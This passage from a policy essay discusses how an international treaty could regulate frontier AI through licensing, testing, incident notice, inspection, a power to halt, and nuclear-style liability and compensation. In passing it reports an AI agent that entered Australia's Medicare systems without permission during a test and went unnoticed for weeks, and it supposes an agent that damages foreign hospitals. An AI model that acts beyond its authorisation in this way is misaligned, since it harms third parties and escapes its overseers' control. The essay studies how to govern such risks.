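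The treaty is not in force either. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Union is not a member state, so the treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

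### What an AI duty could specify

A stronger treaty could combine a duty to legislate with operating rules like those for the Trail smelter. It might require the following, with illustrative deadlines.

1. Licensing: each state must forbid companies under its jurisdiction to train or use a model above a set threshold without a licence, even on computers they rent abroad.
2. Testing: independent experts must test the model before the company connects it to the internet, even for internal use, and again before release.
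3. Incident notice: a company must tell its government within 24 hours of learning that its model has entered or damaged someone else's system without permission. The government must tell the affected state within another three days.
4. Inspection: officials must be able to enter the company's premises, read its logs and repeat its tests. Each year the government must report how many inspections it made and what it did about violations.
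5. Power to halt: the government must be able to stop training, a test or a public service immediately, and must name an official whom other governments can reach at any hour.

Regulators usually set the threshold by how much computation a company uses to train a model. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk. California's frontier law applies above 10²⁶. A fixed number goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, so the treaty should let a technical committee change the number without a new round of ratifications.

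Under these deadlines, Australia would have heard about the Medicare intrusion by 16 August 2026, more than three weeks earlier than it did. But the deadlines would not have shortened the roughly eight weeks OpenAI took to notice the intrusion, so a licence should also require companies to monitor their agents during tests.

The United States has taken voluntary steps in this direction. On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, according to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A week earlier, Axios reported that the White House wanted companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. A treaty could make disclosure a legal duty and ensure that foreign victims are also told about incidents.

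The American export-control directive against Anthropic cut off foreign users for two weeks and alarmed Europeans who depend on American technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). A treaty should therefore set conditions for using the power to halt. Without them, a government could cut off foreign customers for commercial or political advantage and claim it was acting for safety.

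Inspection would be the hardest duty for other states to check, since governments will not let rivals examine their developers' models. An international team could instead check the national regulator's work, for example by reviewing its inspection records. Chesterman proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He also suggests requiring every AI system's conduct to be traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one country. An injured state would then know which government to approach.

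Governments could also act through the companies that rent out computing power. *From Compute to Coercion*, a proposal for an academic paper, examines how a state could meet its duty of due diligence by regulating these providers. They might have to identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activities and, in some cases, suspend access. The duties would depend on the danger, what the provider knew, and how much control and leverage it had. Providers would owe these duties only under national law.

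This would give a country such as Norway a way to supervise foreign developers that use its data centres. It would also help identify a criminal who rents many computers to run a model with published weights. But a provider may know who its customer is and how much computing the customer uses without knowing what the model is doing. During the Medicare test, a provider would probably have seen only a well-known customer running an ordinary job. Some developers own their data centres, so the rules would have to cover them as well as rental companies.

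### Paying for the damage

Better supervision would not compensate the victims of accidents that still happened. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to nuclear power for a way to compensate them. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear accidents, a reactor's operator is liable even without fault. Private insurance covers at least €700 million, the operator's home state provides at least another €500 million, and the member states together add at least €300 million.

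On those figures, victims of an accident that did €1 billion of damage would get €700 million from insurance and €300 million from the home state. If the damage were €2 billion, the three layers would provide €1.5 billion and leave €500 million uncovered, unless the country had set higher limits. The system helps victims because they claim against one operator, do not have to prove who made the mistake, and avoid the long wait that usually follows a claim between states.

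AI has no obvious equivalent of the reactor operator. If an Irish firm builds an agent from an American model, the treaty could make either company liable. The Irish firm chose the agent's permissions but might go bankrupt after one large claim. The American developer could afford more insurance but may not know what the Irish firm built. Tran thinks choosing a single company may be close to impossible in such a fragmented industry. A treaty could make the choice easier by covering only very large losses and placing liability on developers above the licensing threshold.

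Tran also warns that public money could protect private profits. Governments insured nuclear power because they wanted electricity from it, and a similar subsidy for a commercial chatbot is harder to justify. A fund that large developers paid for would avoid much of this problem, but somebody would have to set each one's contribution before anyone knew how likely a disaster was. High minimum amounts could also keep poor countries out of the system. Other countries might choose not to join, as China has with both main nuclear liability conventions.

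### States alone or companies as well?

A treaty that binds only states can use existing institutions. Governments have courts, police and regulators, and international law already has rules for deciding when a state is responsible. An injured country would also have one party to deal with, the developer's home state, which cannot dissolve or relocate after an accident as a company can.

Governments are also reluctant to let an international body control a valuable industry. Chesterman recalls that in 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international organisation to control all atomic power, from raw materials to power stations, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA, created a decade later, had a more limited role. Its safety standards are not binding, but governments rely on them when writing national laws.

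People who want to bind companies directly can point out that governments are slow. Australia, for example, did not expect to introduce its AI legislation until 2027. An international regulator might be able to change its rules more quickly, but the International Seabed Authority has spent more than a decade on its rules for commercial mining.

Companies also know more about their models than officials do. A government can use that expertise by writing industry standards into national law, without making the companies parties to a treaty. In 1975 more than a hundred biologists met at Asilomar in California and wrote guidelines for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The guidelines matched the level of containment to the estimated risk, and many countries soon made them law or a condition of research funding. Chesterman cautions that almost all of these scientists worked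 for public institutions and trusted one another to observe a moratorium. AI companies compete, so their promises need more checking.

The most serious objection to relying on states is that a developer's home state may refuse to join the agreement. Binding companies directly would not solve this problem by itself, because a treaty has no automatic force over a company in a country that has rejected it. Chesterman accepts that fewer states would adopt stricter international laws. States that do join could still set conditions for foreign developers that want access to their markets, as Australia plans to do alone.

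A state might also join the agreement and then do almost nothing. Suppose it passes the licensing law, opens an office with three employees and never inspects any developers. An AI agent from one of them then does $200 million of damage to hospitals abroad.

Under a duty of care alone, a state that passed a law but carried out no inspections would probably be in breach, since the ICJ expects vigilance in enforcing rules as well as adopting them. But the injured country would have to wait for the damage and then show that proper inspections would have prevented it. The breach could be shown earlier under a duty to legislate that also required enforcement, as resolution 1540 does. The first annual report showing no inspections would then be evidence of a breach. If the treaty required only that the state pass a law, the state would have complied.

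Under sponsorship, the international authority could suspend the developer's contract even if the home state did nothing, and a state that did nothing would lose the protection it gets for careful supervision. Direct responsibility on the space model would make the state liable for the $200 million whether or not it had carried out any inspections. That would help the hospitals afterwards, but it would give the state a reason to inspect beforehand only if it expected to have to pay.

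An international regulator with power over companies could fine the developer without waiting for the home state. Collecting the fine might be harder, because a government that ignores its own AI law may also refuse to enforce a foreign order. Other member states could agree to collect the fine from the developer's assets in their territory, or to bar its services until it paid. These measures would seriously threaten a developer with customers around the world, but would do much less against one that sold only at home. They also could not recall a model whose weights were already public.
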